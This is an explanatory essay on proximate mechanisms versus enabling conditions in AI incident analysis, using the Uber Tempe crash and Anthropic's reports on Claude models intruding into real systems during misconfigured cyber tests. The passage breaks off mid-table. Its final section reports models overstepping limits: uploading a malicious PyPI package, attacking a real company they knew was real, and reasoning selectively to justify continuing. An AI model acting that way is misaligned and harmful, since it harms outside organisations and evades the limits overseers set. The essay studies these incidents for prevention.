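# Enabling conditions and proximate mechanisms in AI threat models and incident attribution

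## Causes, conditions and the charge of over-focus

An explanation of a harm can emphasize the act that directly produced it or the circumstances that allowed it. Suppose a walker drops a lit match on a hillside of dry grass that has no firebreak, a strip of bare ground that flames cannot easily cross, and the whole hillside burns. The match and the spreading flames are the proximate mechanism, the last act or process in the causal story that directly produces the harm. The dry grass and the lack of a firebreak are enabling conditions, circumstances that make the mechanism possible or more likely but do not themselves produce the harm.

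The same choice arises when an artificial intelligence (AI) system is involved in harm. If a model, the trained program at the core of such a system, breaks into a company's computers, an investigator can explain the incident as an attack by the model, a result of leaving an open network unmonitored, or a result of commercial pressure on the developer to release early. All three explanations may be true, but they implicate different people and suggest different fixes.

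Ideas close to "enabling situation", which is not an established term, go by several names. Air accident investigators speak of contributing factors. Annex 13 of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets the international rules for their work, defines these as actions, omissions, events or conditions whose absence would have made the accident less likely or its consequences milder. IFALPA's *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023), a position paper from the international pilots' federation, quotes the definition. A latent condition is a weakness, usually organisational, that exists before an accident and shows its effect only when combined with a trigger. An ICAO working paper uses the term for whatever allowed a breach of the safety defences. Epidemiologists call a cause distal when it lies far back in the chain that leads to a disease,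 and they call anything associated with a higher chance of disease a risk factor, whether or not it helps cause the disease.

### Why the line is hard to draw

John Stuart Mill thought the distinction between a cause and its conditions had no scientific basis. In *Of The Law Of Universal Causation*, a chapter of *A System of Logic* (1843), he imagines a person who eats a dish and dies. People would say the dish caused the death, but the death followed from the meal together with the person's bodily constitution, state of health and perhaps even the state of the atmosphere. Mill defines the cause as "the sum total of the conditions, positive and negative taken together", and says nobody has a right, philosophically speaking, to give the name to one of them alone.

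Mill also explained why people still single out one condition as the cause. Eating is an event, whereas a person's constitution is a state that may have lasted for years. The effect starts as soon as the event completes the set of conditions, so the event seems more closely tied to the effect than the states do, though all were equally indispensable. This explanation fits AI harms well, because a model's attack happens at a particular time, while the network it went through may have been open to intrusion for months.

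Mill found absences harder to explain as causes. People say that an enemy surprised an army because the sentinel was off his post, but the sentinel's absence did not create the enemy. Mill argued that they can only mean the surprise would not have happened had he been there. This is the but-for test, which checks whether the harm would have happened without a given factor. Because a full list of such negative conditions would be very long, Mill proposed grouping them under one heading, the absence of preventing causes. That grouping is adequate for logic but of little use to someone who has to decide where to post a sentinel. Missing firebreaks and absent monitoring are also negative conditions.

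H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, writing about causation in law, took the everyday practice of singling out causes more seriously. According to Lipton's *Causation Outside the Law* (1992), they held that a factor that passes the but-for test counts as a cause only if it is a voluntary human act or something abnormal in the circumstances. When an arsonist burns down a house, the arsonist's act is a cause and the oxygen in the air is only a condition. If a fire breaks out in a laboratory designed to be free of oxygen, however, the presence of oxygen is the cause. A later act can also displace an earlier one as the cause. If one person throws a lighted cigarette into bracken and another deliberately pours petrol on the dying flames, the second person, not the first, caused the forest fire. But the earlier act remains a cause if it creates an opportunity that people are known to exploit. Someone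 who leaves a car unlocked overnight in New York is still a cause of its loss, even though a thief took it.

Lipton accepts much of this but thinks the rule about later acts excludes genuine causes. In one of Hart and Honoré's cases, a defendant negligently left a lift shaft open and unguarded. A lad who knew the lift was not there posed as its operator and invited the plaintiff to step in. Lipton is sure the lad deserves blame but thinks people could still count the open shaft among the causes of the injuries. Another of the cases shows that the but-for test is too broad. A driver speeds for a while, slows down, and later collides with a lorry at an intersection. Without the speeding, the car would have reached the intersection at a different time, so the speeding passes the test, yet nobody would call it a cause. Lipton thinks this is because the speeding did not make a collision any more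 likely. The definition of an enabling condition given above also requires that the condition make the outcome more likely.

J. L. Mackie offered a more exact formula. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, considers experts who conclude that a short-circuit caused a house fire. The short-circuit was not necessary, since an overturned stove could also have started a fire, and it was not sufficient, since nothing would have burned without flammable material nearby or with a well-placed sprinkler. It was an INUS condition: an insufficient but necessary part of a set of conditions that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the result. For the hillside, let A be the match, X the other members of its set (dry grass, no firebreak), and Y every other set of conditions that would have burned the hillside, such as one that starts with lightning. Then:

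the hillside burns if and only if (A and X) or Y

The match is an INUS condition because neither A nor X is enough without the other. But the dry grass and the missing firebreak also satisfy the definition, so the formula does not distinguish the match from them.

Mackie separates causes from conditions by the causal field, the background that an inquirer holds fixed. "What caused this man's skin cancer?" may mean "Why did he develop it now and not before?", and the answer may be a dose of radiation. If it means "Why did he develop it when other men exposed to radiation did not?", the radiation is part of the background and cannot be the answer. Mackie calls it generally arbitrary whether a feature counts as background or as a possible cause, though nobody can treat it as both at once. So an investigator who asks only what in a model led it to attack has already treated the open network as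 background, and the answer will leave the network out even if nobody has judged it unimportant.

### Blame, explanation and prevention

If the choice of cause depends on the question, it matters why people are asking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* distinguishes three uses of the idea of cause. The first, for predictions and recipes, emphasizes the whole set of conditions, as Mill did. The second, explanation, selects the conditions that best account for the outcome. The third, attributing responsibility, also involves selection, but to settle which outcomes belong to a particular agent. In Hart and Honoré's example, an Indian peasant may identify drought as the cause of a famine, while a world food authority identifies the government's failure to build up reserves.

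According to the same entry, modern law assigns responsibility only to human beings and to bodies with legal personality, such as companies and states. A model therefore can't be sued, as the walker who dropped the match can. Anyone who wants to hold a person responsible for what a model did has to look at who built it, who gave it access and who failed to watch it, and many of those facts are enabling conditions.

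The strongest defence of ordinary judgements about causes is that they help with prevention. Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) argue in *Cause and Norm* that people tend to call "cause" the factor that would be a suitable target for intervention. In an experiment they describe, administrative assistants in a philosophy department may take pens from the receptionist's desk, but professors may not. An assistant and a professor each take one, and the receptionist later has no pen for an important message. Both acts contributed equally to the problem, but only the professor broke a rule. Subjects agreed that the professor caused the problem, with an average rating of 5.2 on a scale from 1 to 7. Subjects who rated the same statement about the assistant disagreed.

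Rarity has a similar effect. Woodward, in *What Explains Causal Selection?*, discusses a measure that Icard and colleagues proposed in 2017 to predict how strongly people will rate a factor as a cause. When an effect needs both C and A, the score of C is:

1 − Pr(C) + Pr(A) × Pr(C)

Here Pr is the probability that a factor is present. Suppose someone drops a match on the hillside one day in a hundred, and the grass is dry half the time. The match scores 0.995 and the dry grass 0.505, so the measure predicts that people will name the match as the cause. If smokers drop matches every other day and the grass is dry one day in a hundred, the scores are reversed. The measure fits much but not all of the experimental evidence.

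These results suggest why people might over-focus on mechanisms. If weak security is common and models that attack outsiders are rare, people will tend to name the model as the cause. A rule requiring stronger security would make them more likely to name the weak security, because it would then be a breach. Neither tendency reflects how much harm changing either factor would prevent. Woodward accepts that people often select causes for a purpose, such as finding the best intervention, but adds that they sometimes select the wrong factors for that purpose.

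### Incidents, hazards, threat models and evaluations

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system is implicated in harm, but definitions vary in scope. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes alleged harms and near harms. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counts only harms that have happened, but it includes circumstances and series of events as well as single events, and the AI system's contribution can be direct or indirect. The AIAAIC Repository, another public collection, specifies a "sudden" event, which fits poorly with harm that builds up slowly. Most reporting laws define their own, narrower categories.

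A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as a dropped match that goes out in damp grass. A hazard is a circumstance or event that could plausibly lead to an incident, such as a dry hillside, even if no one drops a match. Other high-risk industries routinely record near misses. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for doing so in AI, and they warn that without one, people may fail to identify hazardous conditions.

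The other two terms concern harm that may not have happened yet. A threat model is a structured account of how AI could lead to a given harm, for example by helping a criminal attack a power grid. Some threat models also cover structural risk, which arises from how AI changes incentives and institutions. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, under conditions the testers choose.

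### Three versions of the charge

The charge of over-focus is that people who write AI threat models, keep incident databases, draft reporting laws and design evaluations focus too much on proximate mechanisms and too little on enabling conditions. The charge combines three claims that could each be true or false independently.

The easiest claim to check is that conditions go unrecorded. Reviewers can read the forms, database entries and threat models to see whether they have a place for things like access, oversight and commercial pressure, and whether anyone fills it in. The claim would be supported if entries omit conditions that a fuller investigation of the same event established, and refuted if entries regularly name them. An empty field is weaker evidence than it looks, because whoever filled in the form may not have known the conditions. According to Sidhu and colleagues, an investigator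 needs records of design changes, oversight structures and approval pathways to tell whether governance choices contributed to an incident. Public databases rely largely on news reports and public submissions, which will seldom contain such records.

Reports may instead record the conditions but give them little weight. The evidence for this is how people use what was recorded. If a report described absent monitoring over several pages, but its severity rating, headline finding and remedies all concerned the model, that would support the claim. Remedies aimed at the monitoring would count against it. Word counts are not enough to test the claim, since a condition may deserve only one line. The test also needs an independent view of how much the condition mattered, which leads to the claim about prevention.

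This last claim is that changing conditions would prevent more harm than changing mechanisms. One incident can almost never show this. If the fire needed both the match and the dry grass, then removing either would have prevented it, and the but-for test gives the same answer for both. The difference appears across many incidents. Suppose that hillsides burn because of matches, lightning or sparks from machinery, always on dry grass:

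(match or lightning or spark) and dry grass

Taking away matches prevents some of these fires. Keeping the grass wet prevents all of them. Mackie mentions a criminal organisation that would have sent other members if Smith and Jones had not committed its crime. Arresting those two in advance would have prevented nothing, and Mackie allows that the organisation might be called a deeper cause. The pattern can also run the other way:

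match and (dry grass or dry heather or dry leaves)

If a model will exploit any weakness it finds, closing one leaves the others open, which is a reason to change the model itself. The claim that prevention should target enabling conditions would gain support if one condition recurred behind many different mechanisms, or if the same model did much less harm where the condition was absent. It would lose support if one mechanism produced harm under widely varying conditions. Cost also matters, because a condition behind every case may be very expensive to change.

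The opposite worry is that attention to conditions has no natural end. Mackie points out that a set of conditions strictly sufficient for the house fire would have to include the earth's not being destroyed by a nuclear explosion just after the short-circuit. Requiring each factor to raise the probability of harm excludes some of these conditions, but not all. In a case that Woodward takes from the philosophers Bebb and Beebee, plants die because Jack, the gardener responsible for them, did not water them. The Queen did not water them either, and they would have lived if she had. People name Jack as the cause because watering the plants was his job. Many lists of missing safeguards rest on a similar judgement about who ought to have done what, and an analyst who leaves that judgement unstated can extend the list at will.

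Naming conditions can also excuse whoever acted. An AI developer may point to a customer's open network when its model has done something it should not do in any network. Naming the mechanism can excuse whoever created the condition. In the lift-shaft case, the defendant who had left the shaft open was not liable because of the lad's trick. Lipton separates cause from blame, so that the open shaft can be a cause of the injury whoever deserves the blame. Similarly, in aviation, identifying a cause does not imply fault or liability under Annex 13. This separation is harder to maintain when a company investigates its own AI system, because the company may later have to answer in court for the harm, and any condition it names could become part of its defence.

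## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe: probable cause and latent conditions

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Her death was the first involving an autonomous test vehicle, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents. The board does not assign blame, and US law keeps its accident reports out of civil suits for damages, so its investigators could name a condition without giving either side evidence.

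### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software drove the car along a mapped route. An employee in the driver's seat, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB reconstructed the approach from the car's own data:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted path and response |
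|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | vehicle and other, alternating | stationary or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane; plan to steer around |
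| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane; software withholds braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | bicycle | in the car's lane; alert sounds, gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Vasquez takes the wheel |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new. It predicted that an object labelled "other" would stay where it was and that a vehicle or bicycle would probably travel along its lane. It never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. For about four seconds, the software tracked her as she walked across the road but predicted that she would either stay still or travel along the next lane.

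When the software recognized an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it did not brake. Uber had programmed it to wait one second whenever avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g) or a very abrupt change in braking. During that second, the software checked the hazard again and the operator could take over, but she received no alert. Uber said it was worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision altogether. By then hard braking could not prevent it, so the software sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually.

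Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where, according to the NTSB, she had put her phone. Her account with a video service was streaming a television show for the whole trip. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

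### Probable cause and contributing factors

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the vehicle operator's failure to monitor the driving environment and the automated driving system because her phone had distracted her. It attributed three contributing factors to Uber's inadequate safety culture: inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people who supervise a reliable machine to stop paying attention. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

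The evidence against Uber's procedures was strong. Its software made no allowance for jaywalking, even though its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators routinely met jaywalkers, and its training course used motorized dummies to simulate pedestrians. The self-driving unit had no safety division and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, was also its safety manager. A camera filmed each operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's before the crash. Uber had also stopped putting a second employee in each car about five months before the crash.

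Companies testing self-driving cars in Arizona did not have to apply for permission, submit a safety plan or meet any condition beyond those for ordinary traffic, as long as a person was in the car. California required a permit. When Uber refused to get one in December 2016, California revoked the registrations of its test cars, and the next day Uber loaded them onto trucks bound for Arizona, according to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022).

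A car driven by software directly caused the harm when it did not brake. Vasquez's inattention, which the board named as the probable cause, resembles the absence of Mill's sentinel. It did not send the car towards Herzberg, but an attentive operator would probably have stopped it. The board's probable cause therefore concerns a missing safeguard, the last one before the impact, and the person responsible for it. This means that the board's division between probable cause and contributing factors does not quite match the division between proximate mechanism and enabling conditions.

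The board addressed none of its six recommendations to the vehicle's operator. Two went to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, two to Arizona, one to the association of state motor vehicle administrators and one to Uber. They call for safety reports for NHTSA to assess, expert review before a state permits testing, and a formal safety management system at Uber. The board did not recommend that operators pay more attention or that Uber change its object classifier. The recommendations show that the board gave considerable weight to latent conditions, although the probable cause alone would suggest otherwise. The board even addressed two of them to NHTSA, which it did not list among the contributing factors.

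Remedies of this kind can be slow. Arizona had not changed its requirements when the board reported in November 2019. Uber expected to have its safety management system fully in place by 2024, but in 2020 it announced the sale of its self-driving unit to the start-up Aurora for $4bn, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023).

Some critics think the NTSB got the probable cause wrong. Visual Expert, a website on human perception in accidents, argues that the finding contradicts the board's own analysis, which stressed how badly people perform when they supervise self-driving cars. "Contradicts" seems too strong, because an attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash, even though operators in her position tend not to stay attentive. Her inattention helps explain why this trip ended in a crash when 72 earlier ones had not, and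 the general tendency helps explain why Uber's way of testing was likely to produce a crash eventually. Mackie's concept of a causal field allows for both explanations, since they address different questions. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, addressed the second question in a concurring statement, writing that everything about the sequence was predictable except its exact time and place.

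### Active failures, latent conditions and HFACS

James Reason, a British psychologist, built his model of accidents around the same two questions. An organisation protects itself with a series of barriers, each with weaknesses. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* describes the two kinds of failure he distinguished. Active failures are errors or violations by frontline workers. Latent failures, which correspond to the latent conditions defined earlier, include poor management decisions and flawed designs. The barriers are usually drawn as slices of Swiss cheese, with holes for the weaknesses. Harm occurs when a hazard passes through a hole in every slice.

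Some safeguards were missing in the Tempe crash. The Volvo came with a factory-installed system that could warn of a collision and brake for pedestrians, but Uber had it switch off whenever Uber's own software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, assuming ideal sensors and trying 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, engineers from the two companies solved both technical problems, and Uber left the Volvo system on.

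Reason's drawing does not tell an investigator what the holes are. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann, who studied accidents in US military aviation, developed the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) around 2000 to fill that gap. It has four levels, and most of the Tempe findings fit into them:

- Unsafe acts: Vasquez did not watch the road, which HFACS could class as an error, and by the NTSB's account she was using a phone against company rules, which it would class as a violation.
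- Preconditions for unsafe acts: automation complacency, hours alone on a loop she had driven many times before, and software that began to withhold braking without alerting her.
- Unsafe supervision: supervisors who seldom checked recordings, and the assignment of one operator to each car.
- Organisational influences: no safety division or safety plan, and a decision to disable the Volvo system without fully replacing it.

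Wired also reported evidence that belongs at the upper levels of HFACS. Former employees recalled leaders demanding that operators "crush miles", and some had heard that Uber removed the second operator to spread labour costs over more driving. Uber denied that cost was a factor. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers urging them to restore the second operator and cut the fleet. HFACS has a category for supervisors who fail to correct a known problem, so an investigator using it would have reason to find out who read the email.

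This sorting leads to mostly managerial interventions: regular video checks, two people in a car, and a safety department that does not report to the testing team. Uber adopted all of these after the crash. There is good evidence that the problem they address went beyond one operator. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in the few recordings it checked. It retrained nine and fired nine, but left in place the arrangement that had tempted them. According to Wired, two of those fired said they would never have picked up the phone with a colleague beside them. They had an obvious motive to say so, but Google had seen similar behavior in 2013, when employees testing its cars on their commutes typed on phones, curled their eyelashes and slept.

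Correcting the mechanism would also have prevented this crash. Uber re-ran it in simulation with software from September 2018, and the new version recognized Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. But Uber developed that software after the crash had revealed the problem with jaywalkers. The NTSB argued for extra safeguards on the grounds that a system under development will fail in ways its makers have not yet found, and that an attentive second employee or an independent braking system could catch many different failures. Because one missing safeguard can let many different failures cause harm, the case supports the claim that changing conditions would prevent more harm than correcting individual mechanisms.

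HFACS is an awkward fit for accidents involving automated systems. Its lowest level covers only human acts, so the software's failure to recognize a pedestrian can be classified only as part of the operator's technical environment. The highest of its four levels is the organisation, which leaves no place for Arizona or NHTSA, although some later variants add a fifth level for outside influences. Reason's own model is broader. *Role of human factors in pediatric cardiac surgery*, which applies it to hospitals, counts regulators and governments among the sources of latent failures.

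The HFACS categories can also include findings that do not help explain the crash. The NTSB criticized Uber for having no fatigue programme and for applying its drug-testing rules sporadically, yet it found that neither fatigue nor impairment of the operator played a part. These lapses are evidence about the company's safety culture, but they fail the but-for test as causes of this crash. An analyst filling in HFACS has to separate such evidence from causes.

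A more basic objection is that the picture of aligned holes treats failures as independent. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes holes that open and close at random and line up by chance. Suppose that each of three safeguards fails one day in ten. If they fail independently, all three fail together one day in a thousand. Now suppose that managers neglect safety on one day in five, that each safeguard independently fails half the time on those days, and that none fails otherwise. Each still fails one day in ten, but the chance that all three fail together is

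1/5 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/40

which is 25 times higher. Tempe looks much more like this. The board traced three of its contributing factors to one safety culture, and the safeguards leaned on each other. Uber let its software withhold braking because an operator was there to step in, while the operator had little reason to stay alert because the car so rarely needed her.

Reason never required the holes in his Swiss cheese model to be independent, which answers the objection to the theory. In a 2000 article in the *British Medical Journal*, he argued that latent conditions can both provoke errors on the front line and create lasting weaknesses in the defences, so one management decision may open holes in several slices. But the diagram doesn't show connections between holes, and someone who multiplies the slices' failure rates will be badly overconfident. Control-structure analysis, which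 maps who constrains whom, shows these connections explicitly.

### Haddon's matrix

The choice of model matters in practice because its assumptions shape the procedure of an analysis and, through that, its results, as *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* points out. Injury epidemiology starts somewhere else. William Haddon, a physician who became the first head of the federal agency that preceded NHTSA, thought of injury as damage done by energy, and around 1970 he set out a grid for finding places to intervene. The rows are phases. Factors before the crash affect whether it happens, factors during it affect how badly people are hurt, and factors after it affect whether they survive and recover. The columns are the person, the vehicle and the environment, which can include laws and institutions as well as roads. For Tempe, the NTSB's findings fill it in like this:

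| | Person | Vehicle | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Distracted operator; pedestrian impaired and outside a crosswalk | No allowance for jaywalkers; Volvo warning and braking off | Brick paving on the median that looked like a path; nearest crosswalk 380 feet away; no state review of test plans |
| During | Pedestrian without protection; operator belted and unhurt | Impact at 39 mph; no hard braking to soften it | 45 mph speed limit |
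| After | Pedestrian died at the scene | Recorded data available to investigators | Police there within about 6 minutes, medical help within about 10 |

The middle row changes the problem from preventing the crash to making it survivable. Uber's software gave up on hard braking once a collision had become unavoidable, which is just when a slower impact could still matter. The energy of a moving car rises with the square of its speed, so an impact at 25 mph involves about 41 percent of the energy of one at 39 mph:

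(25 / 39)² ≈ 0.41

Uber later programmed its software to brake hard even when braking could only lessen an impact, and it cut its top test speed from 45 to 25 mph. Both changes can make a crash less severe even if the operator isn't paying attention and the software doesn't correctly recognize a jaywalker in time to stop.

The matrix also draws attention to the median, which had an X of red brick that looked like a walkway, along with four signs telling people not to cross. After the crash the city replaced the bricks with rocks and added more signs. An analyst who asked only about Uber's management would miss the median's design, though it may not have mattered much, because investigators could not determine how Herzberg had reached the median, and the previous ten years of records showed no pedestrian injured on that stretch of road. However, the matrix has no natural place for the pressure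 to accumulate miles or the decision to send operators out alone. An analyst can put these in the environment column, but nothing in the grid prompts a search for them. HFACS does prompt that search, but it would not lead an analyst to the design of the median.

### The board, the prosecutors and the database

Officials initially suggested that Herzberg was at fault. The day after the crash, Fortune (2018) reported that Sylvia Moir, Tempe's police chief, thought Uber was probably not at fault, because the video showed that Herzberg had come "from the shadows right into the roadway". The video made Herzberg look harder to see than she was. Three days later, police re-enacted the approach under the same lighting, with an officer in dark clothes holding a bicycle, and the officer in the car could see the one with the bicycle from 637 feet away.

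The local prosecutors' office had worked with Uber, so the attorney of another Arizona county took over the charging decision. In a letter, Polk (2019) found no basis for criminal liability for the company but gave no reasons. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* reports that prosecutors charged Vasquez, the operator, with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020, and asks whether anyone in her situation could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

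At that hearing, Newsday reported, the prosecutor Tiffany Brady told the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only". Her lawyer, Albert Jaynes Morrison, replied that a crash had been a matter of time with no second employee in the car. Her lawyers also disputed that she had been watching the television show, saying that she had been looking at a work messaging program on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. If they were right, the distraction came partly from her job.

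The prosecution fits Hitchcock and Knobe's finding about broken rules. Arizona law forbids drivers to watch television images, and Uber forbade operators to use phones. But Uber broke no federal safety standard by switching off the Volvo system, and it needed no permit to test with one inattentive person in the car. A weakly regulated company has fewer rules to break, so its employee's breach stands out more. A criminal case also requires a defendant, so Arizona's own lack of oversight could enter the case only as mitigation. The same report called the operator's failure the NTSB's "main cause", though it also listed the contributing factors.

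The AI Incident Database's *Incident 4* presents yet another selection of facts. Its one-sentence description says that an Uber vehicle in autonomous mode killed a pedestrian, and the entry lists Uber as the developer and deployer. None of these fields mentions Vasquez. A machine-generated classification puts the incident under "Lack of capability or robustness", gives AI as the main cause, and records the timing as "Post-deployment", although Uber was still developing the system. The entry links to 25 press reports, including the Wired article that describes the mileage targets and the missing second operator, but not to the NTSB report. Readers could find many of the enabling conditions by following those links, but a researcher who counted incidents by main cause would attribute this one to the AI.

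## Claude's intrusions during misconfigured tests: one set of incidents, two attributions

The safety board, the prosecutors and the database picked out different causes of the Tempe crash, whereas Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reached two different attributions by itself in under six weeks. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during tests. It described this as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure of the model to act as its developers intend. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September, added a fourth incident and concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Anthropic also re-ran parts of these incidents with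 single details changed, much as Uber and Volvo re-ran the Tempe crash in simulation, so the effects of the conditions and the mechanism can be roughly estimated.

### Seven runs and their conditions

All the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Irregular, an outside company that builds such tests, supplied the environment. Seven runs ended in an intrusion:

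- Claude Mythos 5, in one run, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs, could not get the flag from its fictional target, found a real company with almost the same name and attacked that instead.
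- An internal research model, in one run, lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule. It searched nearby addresses and broke into an unrelated company's systems, then stopped when it recognized the company as real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in one run, accidentally made its own target unreachable, tried to abandon the task and failed, and then broke into a third party's machine.

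The proximate mechanism in each case was a model breaking into someone else's system. There were several enabling conditions. The test network had an open path to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. In its prompt, Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access and set no limits on where they could look for the flag. The models ran without the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's released products, chiefly classifiers, which are programs that check a model's inputs and outputs and block attacks. Nobody monitored the runs live, although each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

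Anthropic had deliberately left the safeguards off, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do without them. The open path was an accident that neither company knew about until Anthropic reviewed its records in July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything either.

### The July and September attributions

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs a model through a test). Its models had left the test environment through an open path, whereas OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown vulnerability to get out of theirs before attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access and that their task was to break in somewhere, so they assumed, "arguably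 reasonably", that real systems were simulated. The newest of the three models stopped by itself when it recognized that its target was real, which Anthropic considered consistent with more advanced models behaving better.

The July report included evidence against this reading. Opus 4.7 recognized in all four runs that the company was real, but it carried on. Mythos 5 wrote early in its run that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be "NOT okay", then argued its way back to the view that everything was simulated. Anthropic thought the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behavior. So the report described the mechanism but gave it little weight in the overall judgement. The second version of the over-focus charge describes the same imbalance with the roles reversed.

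A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) took an intermediate position, attributing the incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment issues. Most of its remedies addressed enabling conditions. Anthropic had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asked partners to verify before every test that the network was sealed, to check that the task could be solved, to monitor runs live, and to state what was in and out of scope. It also asked them to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which might be false.

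The September assessment was mostly about the two alignment issues. Anthropic defined biased reasoning as interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify what the model is already doing, and recklessness as a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also withdrew part of its July argument. It had inferred what the models believed from their chain of thought, the working notes a model produces before it acts, and now thought those claims had been too strong.

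One comparison supports the finding of bias in Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each tool result from the run, by itself, to a separate copy of the model. The copies judged that 79 percent of the results probably came from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real only three times, or about 1 percent of the time. It had attributed 72 percent to the simulation and ignored the question for the rest. Some of this gap may be an effect of the prompt rather than a trait of the model, because the copies saw nothing from earlier in the run, including Anthropic's false statement that there was no internet access.

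Another result is harder to attribute to the prompt, which stayed the same throughout. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model had committed to uploading the package, about 88 percent of its answers acknowledged this possibility. The figure had dropped to about 15 percent by action 250 of nearly 1,900 and was close to zero when the model published the package, even though evidence that the internet was real had been accumulating in the meantime.

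*If we had a misalignment warning shot* warns that a bad action is not enough to show misalignment, and that people who have investigated worrying behavior by models have largely found benign explanations. Anthropic's first attribution was also benign, but it moved away from that explanation after studying the incidents more closely.

Anthropic still called the configuration error the "proximate cause" of the incidents in September. Under the definitions used for Tempe, the error was an enabling condition, because it left the network open but did not carry out the intrusions. Anthropic seems to have used the phrase to mean the first layer of defence that failed. Anyone who searches incident reports for the phrase to collect causes would misclassify this error as a proximate mechanism.

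### Component causes

Anthropic believes that none of the intrusions would have happened on a sealed network, so the open path passes the but-for test. The missing classifiers also pass, at least for the first three incidents, because Anthropic ran its classifiers over those records and they would have blocked all three. For the model, the useful test is whether another model in the same position would also have intruded, since removing the model altogether only shows that there would have been no exercise.

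The but-for test cannot rank the factors that pass it, and it can miss causes. If there had been two open paths out of the test network, closing only one would not have contained the models. Each path would therefore fail the but-for test, even though together they let the models out.

Kenneth Rothman, an American epidemiologist, published a model in 1976 that deals with both problems. A sufficient cause is a set of factors that together inevitably produce an outcome, and each factor is a component cause. Most outcomes have several sufficient causes. Epidemiologists draw each sufficient cause as a pie with one slice per component, and a case occurs when any pie is complete. Removing one slice, even one that seems small, prevents every case that would have come from that pie. A component that appears in every pie is a necessary cause. Two open paths would be slices in two different pies. A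 component cause is much the same as Mackie's INUS condition, but epidemiologists use the model to count cases across a population, which Mackie did not set out to do.

All four Claude incidents share the open network, the missing safeguards and the lack of live monitoring. The other slices differ:

| Model | Further conditions | How the model treated the real systems |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | A document in the exercise named a package that did not yet exist on PyPI | Explained away signs that the internet was real |
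| Opus 4.7 | A target it could not beat; a real company with almost the same name | Recognized the company as real and took being able to reach it as permission |
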